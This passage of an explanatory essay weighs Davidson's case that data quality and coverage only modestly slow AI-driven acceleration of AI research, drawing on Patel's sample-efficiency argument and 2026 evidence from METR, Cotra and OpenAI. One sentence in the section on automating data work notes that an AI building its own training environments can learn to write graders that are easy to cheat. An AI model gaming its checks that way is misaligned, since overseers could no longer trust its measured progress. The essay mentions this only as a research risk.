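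The acceleration begins at about the point where a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much from then on, because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. When an AI system does part of the company's research badly, the company can also see what went wrong and build tasks to correct it. Davidson does expect problems with both the data's quality and its coverage to slow the acceleration.

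After the acceleration, AI systems would still know little about most jobs. Davidson expects that by then they would need about as few examples to learn from as people do, so collecting the examples would be quick. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience.

Companies might refuse to share such data, since it often sets them apart from competitors. Davidson answers that an AI company could train a separate version for each customer, and that firms in competitive industries could not refuse for long once a rival had adopted AI. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to do most work in those industries within a year.

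### The two brakes

Progress in data quality is slowed by what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling, the best data that developers can easily get from experts or from things people have built. Filtering removes text far below the ceiling, and expert demonstrations add material close to it. For example, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training data.

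Above the ceiling, there are no existing examples left to collect, so a model has to make better ones than any it has seen, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the result. Developers can already do some of this, for example by having experts write and check tasks that the experts couldn't solve themselves. Davidson still expects making better examples to be harder than collecting good existing work, and it uses scarce compute.

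New techniques slow the growth of coverage. Today's models understand the Transformer because they were trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If AI systems invent a replacement, there will be only a handful of papers about it at first, and models that need many examples will understand it less well. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". Developers could address it by having models write a lot of varied material about each new technique, or by finding ways for models to learn from less data.

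Davidson would be surprised if the two brakes together made the acceleration take more than twice as long.

### Whether every stage slows equally

That conclusion depends on the claim that the brakes make every step harder by about the same proportion. In a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version of the essay, Davidson imagines AI taking 4 months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. With a brake, those steps might take 6 months and 1.5 months. Both are 50% longer, but progress accelerates just as sharply.

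The arithmetic is right for a constant handicap, which changes how long each step takes but not r. A handicap that grows from step to step lowers r. In the example with r at 1.4, each doubling takes 18% less time than the last, so a handicap that grew by 22% per doubling would cancel the acceleration. In Davidson's own example, the handicap would have to grow faster, from 1.5 in the first step to 6 in the second, for both steps to take six months.

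The paradigm tax should shrink over time, since AI systems that learn from fewer examples need less writing about each new technique. The danger comes early, before AI systems can learn well from little evidence. One reader of the essay argued that good research judgment requires this ability because the field keeps changing, and that AI systems without it might invent a few techniques and then become worse than people at building on them. Davidson also thinks they could fall back below human level for a time, but expects developers to solve the problem.

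It is harder to say whether the quality brake stays constant. If each improvement in training examples requires twice as much thinking as the last, the brake gets stronger unless better software at least doubles the efficiency of thinking in the same period. Checking could also become harder as the work moves further beyond what people understand.

Davidson also considers a case in which r might rise once AI systems pass the human ceiling. If data becomes gradually harder to improve as it approaches that ceiling, past progress already includes the slowdown. Davidson leans towards a sudden change instead, but notes that data in many fields is already near the ceiling and that progress there may not have slowed. If it hasn't, the ceiling probably has only a weak slowing effect. However, progress is best measured in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make better-than-human data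 easiest to produce.

Nobody seems to have published the measurement that would settle this. A developer could let a model think at length, train it on its best answers, repeat the process several times, and record how much compute each improvement of the same size takes. Until someone does this, a forecaster could use Davidson's doubling as the central case and add a scenario in which the handicap grows.

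### How easily AI can take over data work

Much data work suits automation because experiments can test it. Ultra-FineWeb tested a candidate corpus in about 110 GPU hours. An AI system could propose a filter, run the trial, read the scores and try again. A thousand trials would take 110,000 GPU hours, not much more than the 80,000 that FineWeb used. AI systems can also build many kinds of environment, including ones for AI research, where code is easy to check and AI companies already employ the experts.

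Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports guesses that developers use around 20% of their compute to generate data. Small trials can rank datasets in the wrong order for large models, so AI systems would still need some large training runs to confirm their choices.

Critics doubt that the remaining data is so easy to make. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, told Transformer that much of what AI researchers know is unwritten and that some of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first months of recordings wouldn't be enough, and developers would need more time to learn how to use them. He thinks such delays could add several years.

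Because a software intelligence explosion by definition needs little new hardware, Reed's point about research judgment matters more to it than the TSMC example. A researcher may not learn for months whether a direction was worth pursuing, and finding out may require a large training run. An automatic grader can't shorten that wait, although it can check the code in the meantime.

Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI developers, says experts are scarce. For example, tasks that train models to resist malicious instructions need specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few good ones to hire. He warns that developers who go too fast will "just produce slop". Trajectory Labs profits from demand for expert-made environments, but his account fits the quality problems that other builders report. An AI system that builds its own environments can also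 learn to write ones whose graders are easy to cheat.

Feedback is even slower outside the data centre. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, which learned by repeated practice, as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, but the cars took decades because safety limited how fast developers could try each new version.

Both sides can be right about different kinds of data. Filters, mixtures and coding tasks could improve almost as fast as AI systems can run experiments. Demonstrations of judgment may improve only as fast as people can provide and check them. A forecaster who gives all data progress a single rate after automation has to decide which kind will hold back AI research, and there is little evidence to base that decision on.

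### The dispute over sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to become good at something. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference. The ratio of tokens to words is 50,000 to 500,000 for models trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens, and reaches a million at 200 trillion.

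The usual reply is that people don't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain, and a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 16 years learning how objects move. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes, so evolution can't have stored the equivalent of a trained model there. Patel says that even counting those 16 years, a teenager has needed at least a thousand times less data than Waymo's or Tesla's cars.

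The genome argument is weaker than it looks, because a small amount of inherited information could still make learning much faster, for example by setting up the brain to look for objects, causes and other people's intentions. Patel partly allows for this by suggesting that evolution found good learning settings. On that view, people have a better learning algorithm, and developers might be able to find one too.

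Others object that the comparison ignores what people see and feel. Patel estimates that counting all the senses brings the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would reduce the gap to between 100-fold and 10,000-fold. But people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, so most of that sensory data doesn't seem necessary.

A further objection is that the brain is larger than any model, with about 100 trillion connections against perhaps 5 trillion parameters, and larger models learn more from each token. The Chinchilla loss formula puts a limit on this. For a model with the best balance of parameters and tokens, the error from limited size is about 0.82 times the error from limited data. An infinitely large model would have no size error, so its data error could be 1.82 times as large for the same total loss. Since that error shrinks as D^0.28, the model would need

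1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

times less data. Patel rounds this to ten. The formula comes from models far smaller than the brain and assumes the same kind of training throughout, so it shows only that making current models larger won't close the gap.

Forecasts depend more on the data needed to learn one more skill than on the total since birth. Davidson points out that models already learn much more efficiently from examples in their prompt than from training. Patel replies that even after pretraining, developers need hundreds of experts to teach a model a skill that an educated person would pick up from a few lessons. Davidson acknowledges that models' learning within a prompt is less flexible than human learning and doesn't last as long.

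How long wider deployment takes depends largely on how much more experience an AI system needs than a person to learn a job. If a person needs three years to become good at a job, Davidson's 300 years of recordings are 100 times as much experience. An AI system that needed 10,000 times as much experience as a person would require 30,000 years of recordings for one occupation. Collecting them in four months would take about 90,000 people, which is more workers than many occupations have.

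Patel and Davidson both describe a plan in which automated researchers solve this problem before AI spreads to most jobs. Davidson expects success because people show that efficient learning is possible, and because learning algorithms transfer well between fields even when trained models don't. The Transformer, for example, was designed for text but also works for images and sound. Patel doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years, and Davidson agrees that the trend is unclear. Past progress is weaker evidence of how quickly research can produce a better learning algorithm when more of that progress came from data. A forecaster who credits most past gains to data therefore shouldn't use the total software rate to predict when AI will learn as efficiently as people.

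### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is the strongest public evidence that AI is accelerating AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4× when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up.

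METR measured the speed-up against March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, when reasoning models and reinforcement learning were on the rise.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so software has to make up the whole difference. If compute grows 4× a year and software normally grows 10×, software progress has to become about 2.6 times as fast. Research also depends on compute for experiments, which limits how much extra labour can help. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of 2.6, or nearly sevenfold. After allowing for ideas becoming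 harder to find, Cotra estimates about 10×, close to the 12× that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Davidson does nearly the same calculation in reverse in footnotes, and suggests that when AI systems match human researchers, the two together would provide about ten times the labour and double overall progress. The similarity doesn't show that Anthropic's systems have reached that point, because AI can speed people up tenfold on many tasks and still depend on them for the rest.

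OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how much people still contribute. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, and its researchers were running more experiments than ever, partly because they had more compute. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures.

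None of these public results separates data work from algorithm work. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases, one of which, "Build", covers both code and datasets. METR saw more detailed internal data, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of it as covering pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, but Anthropic's redactions keep much of the key evidence from the public. Even an unredacted split between pretraining and reinforcement learning wouldn't separate data work from algorithm work, because both stages depend on data and algorithms.

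The missing split affects how far a forecaster should extend the trend. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If AI mainly helps by building environments for checkable tasks, the human-quality ceiling could slow that trend soon. If AI mainly helps by finding better training methods, the compute bottleneck matters more. Companies could help forecasters by labelling each successful experiment as a change to data, to the training recipe or to both, and publishing how much each group contributed to new models with and without AI assistance.
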